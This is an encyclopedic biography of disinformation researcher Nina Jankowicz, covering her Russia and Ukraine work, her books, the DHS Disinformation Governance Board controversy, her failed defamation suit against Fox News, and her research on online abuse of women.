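# Nina Jankowicz: career from Russia and Ukraine disinformation work to the American Sunlight Project

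## How did Nina Jankowicz come to work on Russian disinformation?

Nina Jankowicz is an American researcher and writer who works on disinformation and online abuse. Many Americans first heard of her in 2022, when the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) appointed her to run its short-lived Disinformation Governance Board. She now runs the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit she co-founded in 2024. Before joining DHS, she spent most of a decade working on Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, first supporting democracy activists and then studying how governments cope with Russian propaganda.

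Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads with intent to deceive, whereas misinformation is spread in good faith. An influence operation is a coordinated effort, often by a state, to shape opinion or politics in another country, usually while hiding its source. It may involve disinformation, money or street protest. When Sjostrom, in *A chat with Nina Jankowicz*, asked her in 2018 to define disinformation, she complained that people confuse it with the wider Russian campaign, which also includes funding for political parties and "government-organized" NGOs, groups that pose as independent. In a later interview, Bryn Mawr College's *Nina Jankowicz '11 Publishes Book on the Information War*, she added cyberattacks and the infiltration of cultural and media organisations to these tactics. The distinction matters for policy because fact-checking cannot stop the funding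 of fringe parties.

### Bryn Mawr, Georgetown and the National Democratic Institute

Jankowicz completed a double major in Russian and political science in 2011 at Bryn Mawr, a women's college in Pennsylvania, though she hadn't planned to when she arrived. She spent a semester of 2010 at Herzen State Pedagogical University in St Petersburg and wrote her thesis on social movements in Poland, such as Solidarity, the trade union that led the opposition to communist rule. A Bryn Mawr course on language policy introduced her to ethnic tension in Estonia, which became the subject of a chapter in her 2020 book. She then took a master's degree at Georgetown University's Center for Eurasian, Russian and East European Studies. According to *Nina Jankowicz*, a biography from her literary agent, Andrew Nurnberg, she speaks fluent Russian and proficient Ukrainian and Polish. These languages are especially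 useful to her because her research relies largely on interviews.

After Georgetown she joined the National Democratic Institute (NDI), a US nonprofit founded in 1983 that trains and supports democratic activists and institutions abroad. The National Endowment for Democracy, which the US government established, funds NDI. NDI began work in Russia in the 1980s with political training, debates and exchanges for young politicians, according to OVD-Info's *National Democratic Institute for International Affairs*.

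Jankowicz managed its democracy-assistance programmes for Russia and Belarus. Her short public descriptions of the job don't specify how much of it was grant administration and how much was direct contact with activists. Her most concrete account is in an Irish Tech News interview, *Trump, Russia, and how not to lose the information war*, where she recalled that activists in authoritarian countries often found technology a safer way to reach their constituents. As the Ukraine crisis began in 2013, she said, she and her colleagues saw that technology could also do harm.

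Moscow regarded groups like NDI as instruments of American subversion. Jankowicz told Bryn Mawr that Russian propaganda portrayed the institute's staff as "CIA-sponsored instigators of color revolution", a reference to the uprisings that brought down several post-Soviet governments. She rejects that description. Russia wrote its hostility into law in May 2015. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Bans More International Organizations* (2016), the new statute let the authorities declare a foreign organisation "undesirable" and ban it from the country if they judged that it undermined Russia's defence or security.

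In July 2015, Russia made NDI's funder, the National Endowment for Democracy, the first organisation on its list of banned "undesirable" groups. Prosecutors accused the endowment of working to discredit election results and army service, and said it had allocated $5.2 million to Russian organisations for such purposes in 2013-14, according to The Moscow Times' *US National Endowment for Democracy Becomes Russia's First Undesirable Organization* (2015). NDI became the fifth organisation on the list in March 2016. When American diplomats raised the ban at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, Russia's envoy there, Lukashevich, replied that Moscow had explained its law many times and saw no sense in doing so again (*Regarding the inclusion of an American non-governmental organization*, 2016). NDI responded that the law's real purpose was to isolate the Russian people, according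 to RFE/RL's *Russia Places U.S. Organization On 'Undesirable' List*. Jankowicz therefore first encountered Russian propaganda as one of its targets, which gave her direct knowledge of it but also means she has never written about it as a neutral party.

### A year in the Ukrainian foreign ministry

Ukraine's Euromaidan revolution, the mass protests that drove out a Kremlin-aligned government in early 2014, made Jankowicz want to work there. She went on a Fulbright-Clinton Public Policy Fellowship, an American programme that placed her with the Ukrainian government. According to the State Department's *Fulbright Public Policy Fellowship*, the programme began in 2012 and places Americans in foreign ministries as special assistants while they carry out their own research. Fordham Career Services' *Full Time Opportunity Fulbright-Clinton* (2015), a call for applicants from the year before she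 went, says that the US embassy, with the local Fulbright commission where one existed, found the host ministry and then supervised the fellow.

She moved to Kyiv in 2016 and advised the foreign ministry on strategic communications, which is the planning of what a government says, to whom and through which channels. Fulbright places her in the ministry's Office of the Spokesperson. Jankowicz, Fulbright and her later employer all say that she advised the ministry, but their descriptions don't name any campaign she shaped or recommendation the ministry adopted. Her publisher makes the broader claim that she "has advised these governments" across Central and Eastern Europe. In her own testimony, she describes an advisory post in one ministry, and elsewhere in the region interviews with policymakers, briefings and work "alongside" them.

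During that year, she watched Ukraine introduce measures to protect its media from Russian influence, and she followed the 2016 US presidential election from Kyiv as Americans discovered that Russia had interfered in it. She says she got the idea for her book then.

### The Wilson Center and Congress

From 2017 to 2022 Jankowicz held fellowships at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. She started in its Kennan Institute, which studies Russia and its neighbours, and was Disinformation Fellow in the centre's technology programme from September 2019 to May 2021, according to the Wilson Center's *Nina Jankowicz*. In one project there, she set out to compare how legislatures regulate social media and to put legislators through a simulated disinformation crisis. She began her second field of research with another project, on the abuse of women online.

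The fellowships also took her to Congress, where her message broadened over three years. At a November 2018 briefing, transcribed in the Helsinki Commission's *Lies, Bots, and Social Media* (2019), she called social media platforms' self-regulation a failure. As evidence, she said that more than a hundred Facebook and Instagram accounts, probably controlled by Russia's Internet Research Agency, had still been active the day before that month's elections, and that Facebook removed them only after a tip from the FBI. The agency was a St Petersburg company, often called the "troll factory", whose staff posed as Americans online. She proposed an independent body that would set common definitions of hate speech and disinformation, hear appeals from users and audit algorithms.

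The following July she presented her fieldwork to a House Appropriations subcommittee. In *United States Efforts to Counter Russian Disinformation and Malign Influence*, Jankowicz (2019) said that advertisers in Ukraine were offering people about $100 a month, roughly a third of the average salary, for the use of their Facebook accounts. This made it possible to run political ads from real Ukrainians' profiles. Disinformation was also moving into closed groups and encrypted messages, where journalists and the platforms could not easily track it.

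By October 2020, Jankowicz had turned much of her attention to disinformation spread by Americans. In *Misinformation, Conspiracy Theories, and 'Infodemics'*, Jankowicz (2020) told the House Intelligence Committee that domestic disinformation "now runs rampant", amplified in Congress and from the White House, and that it did foreign adversaries' work for them. She also said that disinformation "knows no political party". UPI (2020) reported that the committee's Republican members had declined to take part.

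Jankowicz gave her last testimony of the period to an Armed Services subcommittee in April 2021. In *Technology and Information Warfare* (Jankowicz, 2021), she asked for a central point in the federal government, ideally in the White House, to coordinate disinformation policy. She wanted it to involve departments such as education and health alongside the security agencies. Less than a year later, DHS put her in charge of its own coordinating body.

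### *How to Lose the Information War*

In her first book, published in July 2020, Jankowicz examines six cases (Estonia, Georgia, Poland, Ukraine and the Netherlands as one case, the Czech Republic, and the United States) and argues that Russia seldom invents a conflict. Its operatives look for grievances that a society already has and aggravate them, preferably through local people. A government that responds only to the foreign interference leaves those grievances for Russia to exploit again. Jankowicz also criticizes politicians, arguing that countries that fight foreign disinformation while using its methods at home make little progress against either kind.

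Russia exploits different grievances in different countries. In Georgia, where most people distrust Moscow, pro-Russian messages arrive through nationalist or traditionalist domestic outlets, and the Orthodox Church gives the Kremlin another channel. In Poland, Russia used homegrown conspiracy theories. In her 2018 Senate testimony, Jankowicz cited the Czech Republic as a model for training government employees in media literacy and foreign influence.

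The Ukrainian chapter centres on the Netherlands' 2016 referendum on the European Union's association agreement with Ukraine. According to Jankowicz, Russia exploited Dutch doubts about the EU and Ukraine through fabricated videos, state media and front organisations, and allegedly by funding fringe politicians. Dutch voters rejected the agreement. Her summary of the case for Congress describes both the tactics and the result, but it does not estimate how many votes the tactics changed, and the doubts already existed.

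Yaffa (2020), in the New Yorker article *Is Russian Meddling as Dangerous as We Think?*, describes how Jankowicz, a keen amateur actor, found her American case through a Facebook page inviting "show-tune lovers" to a protest at the White House. Progressive groups had planned the event for 4 July 2017, with parodies of songs from *Les Misérables*. The Internet Research Agency contacted real American organisations about it under a false identity and spent $80 on advertising aimed at people within 30 miles of Washington, reaching an estimated 29,000 to 58,000 of them. An organiser whom Jankowicz interviewed had not known of the Russian role and credited the advertising with the good turnout, though this was only his impression. The episode illustrates the agency's method of promoting a genuine protest, which left no false claim for anyone to correct.

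Of the cases Jankowicz has presented to Congress, she described Estonia's most fully, in her testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Election Interference* (Jankowicz, 2018). Estonia's Russian-speaking minority got much of its news from Kremlin-controlled channels, which portrayed Soviet troops as the country's liberators in the Second World War, while most Estonians remember an occupation. Russian speakers gathered on Soviet holidays at the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial in central Tallinn, and Estonian nationalists came to confront them. In 2007 the government decided to move the statue, and the remains beneath it, to a military cemetery on the city's edge. Russian media presented the move as the latest in a series of insults. Rioters wrecked much of the city centre and one person died, while a wave of cyberattacks briefly crippled banks, government services and internet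 access. Jankowicz regards the episode as Moscow's first trial of methods it later used elsewhere.

Estonia's government strengthened its cyber defences and began to name the source of attacks early and publicly. It also tried to give Russian speakers a larger stake in the country. It set up a Russian-language television station to compete with Moscow's, and a leading university opened a Russian-language outpost in Narva, a border city whose population is about 95% ethnic Russian. Eleven years after the riots, Jankowicz told the senators, the Kremlin's messages were finding "fewer footholds" in Estonia.

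Jankowicz conceded that part of the change would have happened anyway, because Russian speakers benefit from living in the European Union and know what life in Russia is like from frequent visits. This makes the value of the outreach hard to judge, and her testimony includes no survey of the minority's views before and after it. At a talk for the Women's Foreign Policy Group (2020), she said that nobody had yet won the information war but that Estonia had come closest. The publisher's summary of *How to Lose the Information War* is bleaker, and describes the responses of five Western governments, "all of which have failed".

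### The case for media literacy

Jankowicz draws on these cases to favor slow remedies over fast ones. In a September 2017 New York Times article, excerpted in Bryn Mawr College's *Nina Jankowicz '11 in NYT* (2017), she argued against "rapid information operations" and for rebuilding Americans' analytical skills. She calls the fast approach "Whack-a-Troll": someone finds a fake account, the platform deletes it, and its owner opens another.

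In her 2018 testimony, Jankowicz explained why corrections and bans have limited effect. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a falsehood people have heard repeatedly is hard to dislodge. Corrections also reach fewer people. She cited a study by Andrew Guess of Columbia University, which found that false information on Twitter outpaced attempts to correct it by about three to one. In May 2017 Ukraine banned two Russian social networks, VKontakte and Odnoklassniki. A year later both were still among the fifteen most-visited sites in the country, and Moscow cited the ban as proof that Kyiv mistreated Russian speakers. In written answers to the committee, *Questions for the Record from Senator Charles E. Grassley*, Jankowicz (2018) added that much Russian material contains some truth or a positive message, which makes it hard for automated filters and fact-checkers to catch.

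For evidence that training works she relies on IREX, an American organisation that taught 15,000 Ukrainians to evaluate sources and recognise emotional manipulation. Eighteen months after the programme ended, IREX compared participants with a control group of people who had not taken part:

| Outcome | Trained participants compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Correctly identified and analysed a fake news story | 13% more likely |
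| Said that they check several news sources | 25% more likely |
| Showed sophisticated knowledge of the news industry | 28% more likely |

The effect lasted a year and a half, which is encouraging, and the control group makes this better evidence than most in the field. But IREX was assessing its own programme, one of the larger gains depends on self-reported habits, and the smallest gain was in the most important skill, telling a false story from a true one.

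Jankowicz told the Senate that education was no panacea and had to accompany sanctions and secure voting systems. She also wants platforms to label proven falsehoods plainly as false and stop promoting them. In 2020 she proposed that the Department of Education fund state grants for schools, universities and libraries, provided the curriculum was strictly non-partisan. She has advised against presenting such lessons as a defence against Russia, because that would politicise them. The plan's weakness is its timescale. She calls these investments "generational", so they offer little to an official with an election a few months away.

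### What reviewers accepted and what they doubted

Reviewers mostly accepted her account of how Russia operates. Gamberini (2021), in *How to Lose the Information War*, a review for the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, found the parallels between Eastern Europe and the United States eerie and endorsed the emphasis on media literacy. Gamberini wanted some of the many Western cases included for contrast. The review also objected to "fake news" in the subtitle, because people now use the phrase for anything politically inconvenient, but acknowledged that Jankowicz addresses the problem of terminology early in the book. From the left, Lawless, in *Book Review*, agreed that the evidence of Russian information warfare is too strong to deny, but objected to American liberals who blame Moscow alone for Donald Trump's rise and so excuse their country's own racism. That complaint does not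 easily apply to Jankowicz, whose argument centres on domestic divisions.

Yaffa called the book "persuasive" and drew on her research, but he raised the deeper question of whether Russian disinformation is as dangerous as Americans suppose. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) summarised the difficulty as separating "intent from impact". Russia plainly meant to disrupt American politics, and its theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016 seems to have had some effect. It is much harder to show that the troll factory's posts changed what anyone believed or how they voted.

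Jankowicz rejected a version of this question in 2018, when she told the Senate that people who asked whether the Russian operation was "effective" or "sophisticated" were ignoring the real fears that made Americans receptive. That is a fair point about vulnerability, but it does not show what effect the operation had. Neither do the figures she gave Congress in 2020. She quoted an Oxford Internet Institute study that found users had shared the agency's posts almost 31 million times and liked them almost 39 million times, but a person may share a post because they already agree with it.

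Later work has given Yaffa's side more support. *From Panic to Policy* (Texas National Security Review, 2024) stresses the limits of foreign propaganda and warns that exaggerated fear of it makes policymakers pessimistic about the public and distracts them from the domestic reasons people lose confidence in democratic institutions. In *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts* (Tech Policy Press, 2024), a group of disinformation researchers cautioned that talk of a "disinformation apocalypse" might help the actors it describes. Jankowicz's advice to repair domestic divisions and teach people to check sources holds up fairly well against this criticism, because it would also help against domestic falsehoods. The claim in her title, that there is an information war and the West is losing it, depends much more on effects that nobody has yet measured.

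## What was the Disinformation Governance Board, and why did she leave it after eleven weeks?

The Disinformation Governance Board was an advisory body inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Several DHS agencies were already responding to disinformation, and the board was meant to give them common rules. DHS appointed Jankowicz as its executive director on 2 March 2022. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the board at a House budget hearing on 27 April. DHS suspended the board on 18 May, Jankowicz resigned the same day, and Mayorkas dissolved it on 24 August.

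She held the post for eleven weeks, but the public knew about the board for only the last three. Some accounts give her tenure as three weeks.

### What the charter gave the board to do

The plan for the board predated Jankowicz's appointment. In September 2021 two senior DHS officials, Robert Silvers and Samantha Vinograd, sent Mayorkas a memo with three options: let the agencies carry on separately, create a governance board to set minimum standards for them, or have a new coordinator supervise their work more closely. Silvers and Vinograd recommended the board, and Mayorkas chose it that month. The public learned of this in June 2022, when two Republican senators, Grassley and Hawley (2022), released the memo, the charter and other papers that a whistleblower had given them.

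Silvers and Vinograd had foreseen some of the trouble. They wrote that DHS should not try to be "an all-purpose arbiter of truth" and that the work needed protection even from "perceptions of politicization". But their examples of disinformation included claims about election security, Covid-19 vaccines and masks, subjects that already divided Americans along party lines.

The charter gave seats to nine DHS offices and agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the disaster agency FEMA. The policy office and the general counsel's office co-chaired the board. The board was to review how the agencies protected privacy and civil liberties, write guidance for them, and coordinate their dealings with other departments, companies and researchers. The agencies remained responsible for "operational responses". In the 2021 memo, this meant publishing facts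 to counter a falsehood, as CISA had done with its "Rumor Control" website during the 2020 election.

Jankowicz chaired a steering group of agency staff, proposed agendas and carried out the board's decisions through that group. She was not a voting member. In *Statement of Nina Jankowicz* (2025), she told a House subcommittee that the board had no operational authority, no budget and no full-time staff except her. But the charter provided for a secretariat of staff on loan, and Hawley later named a deputy, so other people evidently worked for the board part-time.

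Inside DHS, the board had slightly more power than the word "advisory" suggests. Members had to make sure that their agencies would "implement, execute, and follow Board decisions", and agencies were supposed to clear funding proposals for this work with the board. Hawley inferred from the first rule that the board had operational authority. That stretches the text, which concerns DHS's own agencies. The charter did not let the board give orders to citizens or companies.

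### Planned contact with Twitter

The senators' documents include a draft briefing that Jankowicz prepared for Silvers before a meeting on 28 April 2022 with two Twitter executives, Nick Pickles and Yoel Roth. Silvers was to introduce the board, propose that Twitter join "analytic exchanges" with DHS on violent extremism and irregular migration, and ask what information Twitter would find useful. The company already took part in a similar exchange with CISA on election security. The released text contains no request to remove a post or suspend an account.

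The draft is marked "TBC" and has blanks for the length of the meeting and the names of staff. Grassley and Hawley wrote that they did not know whether the meeting had happened and asked Mayorkas to tell them. They also reported a whistleblower's allegation that DHS may have hired Jankowicz for her connections at Twitter. On that point, the notes show only that both executives knew her.

Later versions were less careful and went beyond the draft, which establishes only that DHS planned a meeting. A week after the release, The Washington Times (2022) reported that board members "were already meeting" with Twitter. By November, Hawley was writing that the board had been "engaging with Twitter on possible censorship activities".

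By then, Senator Josh Hawley had obtained hundreds of pages of heavily redacted DHS emails. According to *Hawley Investigation* (2022), from his office, they include plans to meet Meta's head of security policy and repeated requests from Jankowicz for an exchange with "industry partners". The emails also embarrassed Mayorkas, who had told the Senate on 4 May that the board had not met and had not begun its work. They concern the steering group, so his claim that the board had not met may be literally true. But the steering group had met weekly since early February, which makes it hard to defend his claim that work had not begun.

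### The "Ministry of Truth" charge

Opponents' most serious accusation was that the board would police Americans' speech. On 28 April Hawley wrote to Mayorkas that he had at first taken the announcement for satire, and he called the board "almost certainly unconstitutional". Within hours of the announcement, "Ministry of Truth", the name of the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, was trending on social media. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman, both compared the board to Orwell's ministry. On Fox News, Tucker Carlson called Jankowicz the "thought-cop-in-chief", as the journalist Rupar (2026) recalls in *Nina Jankowicz on the golden age of disinformation*.

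Mayorkas told a Senate subcommittee that DHS was "not going to be the truth police". Jankowicz has denied the charge ever since, most fully in a post of 7 December 2026, *You're Wrong About Nina Jankowicz* (Jankowicz, 2026). She maintains that she never had the power or the wish to suppress speech "directly or indirectly", and that the board governed DHS's own speech. By her account, if a rumour spread that the southern border was open to everyone, DHS would publish its actual policy, and the board would advise on how to do that properly. She blames Fox above all, citing the research group Advance Democracy's count that 70% of Fox's segments in the week after the announcement mentioned her or the board. She adds that more than a hundred members of Congress promoted the same falsehoods.

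The charter supports her main point, since the board had no power over anyone outside DHS and so could not take down posts or jail people. Her claim that all the evidence released disproves the accusations is too strong. In a strategy paper on Ukraine, which the senators quoted, DHS officials proposed giving technology companies information that would let them remove content "at their discretion". CISA had already passed election officials' reports of false claims to the platforms before the 2020 vote, under the Trump administration. The board would have written rules for this practice and helped to coordinate it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether such tips amount to censorship. Jankowicz considers them an ordinary exchange of information, after which a private company applies its own rules, while Hawley and Grassley believe the government is enlisting companies to do what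 the First Amendment forbids it to do itself.

### Objections to the name, the mandate and the secrecy

Many critics of the board did not expect it to become an American thought police. Two Republican congressmen, Mike Turner and John Katko, complained of a "complete lack of information" about it. Senator Mitt Romney thought the world would take it as a sign that the United States was spreading propaganda at home. Kevin Goldberg, a First Amendment specialist at the non-partisan Freedom Forum, thought it was wrong for a security department with enforcement powers to take part in decisions about speech. The technology site Techdirt argued that nobody could judge the board while its purpose was so unclear.

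On the left, the media watchdog Fairness & Accuracy in Reporting and the news site Common Dreams criticised the press for covering only the right's complaints. They pointed to DHS's record of abuses against immigrants, Muslims and Black Lives Matter protesters. In The Nation, Lev Golinkin objected to Jankowicz's past association with StopFake, a fact-checking organisation he accused of defending two Ukrainian groups, the Azov Battalion and S14. S14 is known for violent attacks on Roma.

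Jankowicz concedes part of this, calling the name "awful" and the launch "terrible", but says she neither chose the name nor helped conceive the board. She says the mandate's purpose was to protect civil liberties, which the charter does list among its first tasks. But the charter also covered "mal-information", CISA's term for material that is "based on fact" but used out of context to mislead or harm. A government body that coordinates responses to true statements needs to explain very clearly which ones it means, and DHS had not done so. The charter became public three weeks after she resigned.

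### Her past remarks

Critics also searched her old posts and interviews for signs of bias. The best-known example concerns a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The New York Post published a story based on its contents shortly before the 2020 election. Jankowicz tweeted that 50 former national security officials and five former CIA heads believed the laptop was "a Russian influence op", and quoted Donald Trump's retort, "Russia, Russia, Russia". She also said people should view it as a "Trump campaign product".

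Hawley cited the tweet as evidence of partisanship. In their June letter, he and Grassley noted that major news organisations had since verified material from the laptop. Jankowicz replied that critics had taken her remarks out of context. That is a reasonable defence of the tweet, which reports what other people believed, but a weaker one of the second remark, which was her own advice. The laptop's contents could be both genuine and useful to a campaign, but she was encouraging people to distrust a story whose central material turned out to be real.

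The second dispute is about Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer who compiled a since-discredited dossier on Trump's alleged ties to Russia. In an August 2020 tweet, Jankowicz recommended a podcast on which Steele gave "some great historical context about the evolution of disinfo". Grassley and Hawley treated this as proof that she could not recognise disinformation. Her general reply about context is stronger here, because the tweet praises Steele's account of history and does not mention the dossier.

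The senators had a better example in two tweets from November 2016, in which Jankowicz wrote that Trump had "two secret email servers" for communicating with a Russian bank and that the news "confirms our worst fears". In their letter, the senators called the story debunked. She had repeated an unproven allegation as fact, which she advises other people not to do.

The third dispute concerns Birdwatch, the Twitter pilot now called Community Notes, which lets users attach explanations to other people's tweets. In a 2021 interview, Jankowicz described how verified users could "essentially start to 'edit' Twitter" by adding context, as people edit Wikipedia. She liked the idea of adding context instead of removing posts, but expected problems scaling it up and was "not sure it's the solution". Fox hosts and guests told viewers that she wanted to edit other people's tweets. She answered that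 she had endorsed only adding context, and that the interview showed her concern about letting the government, or particular individuals, control information.

Hawley's list also included Jankowicz's reaction to Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. She had said she would "shudder to think" of "free speech absolutists" running more platforms, because marginalised communities already suffered so much of the abuse there. Hawley read this as hostility to free speech. Her comment was about how private companies should moderate their sites, though it was tactless to have on record when taking a government job dealing with speech.

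### A launch "as vague as possible"

Jankowicz says she wanted to answer the critics but DHS stopped her. She described this in April 2023 to the House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, which Republicans had set up to investigate alleged abuses of federal power. Its chairman, Jordan (2023), had written to her in January after two earlier requests for information, and he subpoenaed her in March. The committee released the transcript in May 2024.

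Jankowicz testified that her superiors told her "to be as vague as possible", according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-disinformation chief told to ‘be as vague as possible’ amid board collapse*. Jennifer Daskal, a DHS lawyer and co-chair of the board, passed on the instruction, but Jankowicz believed it came from someone else in the department. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Mayorkas's communications advisers also vetoed her plan to brief Congress. She said the silence "left a vacuum for people to speculate" and that DHS had thrown her "under the bus to some degree".

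This account comes from Jankowicz, who has an interest in blaming her former employer. But Mayorkas also admitted that DHS could have explained the board better, and the department left basic questions unanswered. At the deposition, Jankowicz repeated that her job had not involved censorship, and said that as the granddaughter of a Soviet political prisoner she would have refused it if it had. She declined to discuss her old posts, on her lawyer's advice.

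Meanwhile she was receiving rape and death threats. The Washington Times reported that she told the committee of "tens of thousands of death threats", but elsewhere she has spoken of hundreds of violent threats against her and her family. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the larger one includes all kinds of abuse. Weeks before she was due to give birth, a security consultant she had hired advised her to leave home. DHS publicly condemned the "vile personal attacks and physical threats".

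Attacks on Jankowicz and the board led DHS to suspend it. The department offered to keep her as a policy adviser while it reviewed the board's future. She refused because, she has said, the administration had done too little to answer the attacks.

### *Jankowicz v. Fox News*

In 2023 Jankowicz sued Fox News and its parent company, Fox Corporation, for defamation. A press article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) includes her words from a video appeal for money to bring the case, in which she said that she had lost "peace with my son during his first year". Her complaint put most of Fox's alleged falsehoods into three categories:

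- that she intended to censor Americans' speech
- that DHS had fired her
- that she wanted to let verified Twitter users edit other people's tweets

Fox asked the federal court in Delaware to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides, without hearing witnesses or testing evidence, whether they would amount to defamation. Judge Colm Connolly dismissed the suit in July 2024. According to news reports, he found that 36 of 37 statements were about the board, not Jankowicz. The other was Sean Hannity's description of a department working with media giants for the purpose of "policing information", which Connolly held was not false. The count of 37 evidently leaves out some statements in the suit, since Connolly also ruled on the claims about her departure and Birdwatch.

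Three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the dismissal on 12 September 2025. Restrepo (2025), writing for the panel in *Nina Jankowicz v. Fox News Network LLC*, first addressed the attacks on the board. A defamatory statement must be "of and concerning" the person who sues, meaning that people who know of that person would recognise them as its target. Jankowicz argued that Fox had made her the target by naming her and showing her photograph in the segments that attacked the board. The court rejected this argument because, under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's 1964 decision on libel and public officials, an official cannot turn criticism of a government body into a personal libel. If a photograph were enough, broadcasters could hardly criticise an agency while showing who ran it.

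The judges rejected her complaint about the alleged firing because a statement that is substantially true is not defamatory, even if some details are wrong. DHS had suspended the board, which eliminated her position, and had offered her only a temporary, unspecified alternative, so the court found that saying she "got booted" had the same gist and sting as the truth. The court also held that Fox could call Birdwatch "her fix" because she had said "I like that" about the feature and described it as a kind of editing. This is a generous reading of Fox's coverage, since she had also said she was not sure Birdwatch was the solution, but only the gist had to be accurate.

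The censorship claims failed mainly because the court classed Fox's statements as opinion. Under New York law, which both sides had agreed to apply, that depends on whether a statement has a precise meaning, whether it can be proved true or false, and whether its context signals opinion. Most of the statements were unverifiable predictions about what Jankowicz would do. Fox's commentators also said she was already "censoring" people, but that word can mean deleting posts or merely discouraging some kinds of speech, and they used it in a heated political argument.

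The judges therefore did not find that Jankowicz had censored anyone or planned to. They also did not confirm her account of the board, because they took their description of it from her complaint. They did not need to decide whether Fox had acted with "actual malice", which in libel law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

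## How did online abuse of women and deepfakes become her second subject?

Jankowicz began studying the online abuse of women more than a year before the campaign against her while she was at DHS. In late 2020, as a fellow at the Wilson Center, she led a team that spent two months tracking abuse of female politicians. The work overlapped with her first subject, disinformation, because the team also interviewed women whom Russian, Iranian or Chinese state media had attacked. It found that the smears relied on sexist clichés.

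### *Malign Creativity*

The team published its results in the Wilson Center's *Malign Creativity* (2021), written with Moonshot CVE, a firm that works to reduce violent extremism. *Malign Creativity* distinguishes gendered disinformation from ordinary sexist abuse. A sexual insult is abuse, but a false story that a politician owes her career to sexual favours is also disinformation. The definition has three elements: falsity, malign intent and coordination, though coordination is only "often" present. Coordination is hard to prove when thousands of strangers repeat the same smear.

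The sample was 13 women, ten of them American. The Americans included Kamala Harris, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the Republican senator Susan Collins, according to Hendrix (2021), in *New report examines social media abuse and disinformation targeting female politicians*. The others were Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand, Priti Patel of the United Kingdom and Chrystia Freeland of Canada. Across six social media platforms, the team found more than 336,000 pieces of abusive content from more than 190,000 users. Those users averaged fewer than two pieces each, so suspending a few prolific accounts would have left most of the abuse in place.

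Twelve of the 13 women received gendered abuse, and nine were the subject of gendered disinformation. Sexual narratives made up 31% of the material, transphobic ones 1.6% and racist ones 0.8%. But Harris, who was running for vice president at the time, accounted for 78% of everything the team recorded, so the totals mostly describe her treatment during that election. The study included no male politicians for comparison, so it can't show how much more abuse women receive than men.

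The authors use "malign creativity" to mean the ways abusers get past moderation. Automated filters work best on words and images that moderators already know to be abusive, so abusers use coded nicknames, or memes that make sense only to people who know the context, and keep changing them. A human moderator may need considerable background knowledge to recognize such a post as abuse. The research team also relied on keywords to find abuse, so it probably missed some of the most inventive examples.

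Some of the recommendations would reduce the work that abuse creates for its targets, who have to find, report and block each post themselves. Platforms would accept one report covering many posts, so that moderators could see a campaign as a whole, and employers would help staff with legal fees and mental health care. Other recommendations were for platforms to update their automated filters regularly and track misogyny jointly, as they already do with terrorism, and for Congress to add online harassment to the Violence Against Women Act.

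### *How to Be a Woman Online*

Jankowicz turned from institutions to individual women in her second book, *How to Be a Woman Online* (2022). The five parts of this short, practical guide cover securing accounts, dealing with trolls, building a supportive community, using social media and fighting harassment. She draws on her own experience and that of other women, including the journalist Nicole Perlroth and the video game designer Brianna Wu.

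Publishers Weekly called the book "eminently usable" and Booklist called it "essential". Kirkus Reviews liked its wit but found it repetitive and more like a long blog post than a book. Joshua Huminski wrote in the Diplomatic Courier that it was also useful for readers who didn't need the advice, because it made them ask why women face so much abuse.

Jankowicz's central claim is that online abuse silences women, including those who only see it happen to others. In Literary Hub's *How the Threat of Abuse Silences Women Online*, she cites a 2018 International Women's Media Foundation survey in which 40% of respondents said they had avoided certain stories because of harassment. She also cites a 2019 finding by the National Democratic Institute, her former employer, that politically active women tweeted less after being abused. The second finding is stronger evidence because it concerns women's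 actual behavior rather than their recollections.

### The Centre for Information Resilience

In September 2022, four months after she left DHS, Jankowicz joined the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit that investigates disinformation and human rights abuses. She was its vice president until April 2024 and directed the Hypatia Project, CIR's programme on the abuse of women online.

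The Hypatia Project aimed to document how gendered disinformation relates to hostile state activity and to press governments and companies for better policies. *Announcing The Hypatia Project*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), described smears against women's rights activists, whose opponents called them un-Islamic, promiscuous or paid by foreigners, or accused them of staging incidents to claim asylum. The project also published commentary such as *Reflecting on Five Years of Work on Gendered Disinformation*, in which Jankowicz pointed readers to earlier studies by UNESCO, PEN America and others. CIR continued to use the definition from *Malign Creativity*, which appears almost word for word in its *CIR Gender Disinformation Playbook* (2024).

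In November 2022 Jankowicz registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law that requires people who represent foreign interests in the United States to disclose their work. Conservative outlets reported this prominently, and some readers took it to mean that she was working for the British government. The Washington Examiner's *Former Biden disinformation chief Nina Jankowicz registers as foreign agent* (2022), based on the filing, reports that she listed her duties as supervising research, carrying out business strategy, talking to the media and briefing officials. Blaze Media's *Former DHS disinformation czar Nina Jankowicz registers as foreign agent* adds that CIR expected her to be its ambassador to Congress, federal agencies, technology companies and possible donors.

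According to the filing, as quoted by Fox News, CIR was financed "in part by grants from the U.K. government", including the Foreign Office. That funding probably wasn't the reason she had to register. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a "foreign principal" to include any organisation that is set up under foreign law or has its main office abroad, so CIR would have qualified without any government grants. The law covers activities in the United States such as public relations, fundraising or representing the organisation to officials, and her role included most of these. Government funding can still matter in some cases, because some exemptions are unavailable when a foreign government directs the work or is its main beneficiary.

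Registration therefore doesn't show that Jankowicz was a spy or that British officials told her what to say. It isn't an endorsement either, since the department says accepting a filing does not mean it has assessed the merits. In *Foreign Agents Registration Act*, ICNL, a group that specialises in nonprofit law, calls the statute "overly broad and vague" and says it has been used repeatedly against nonprofits and activists.

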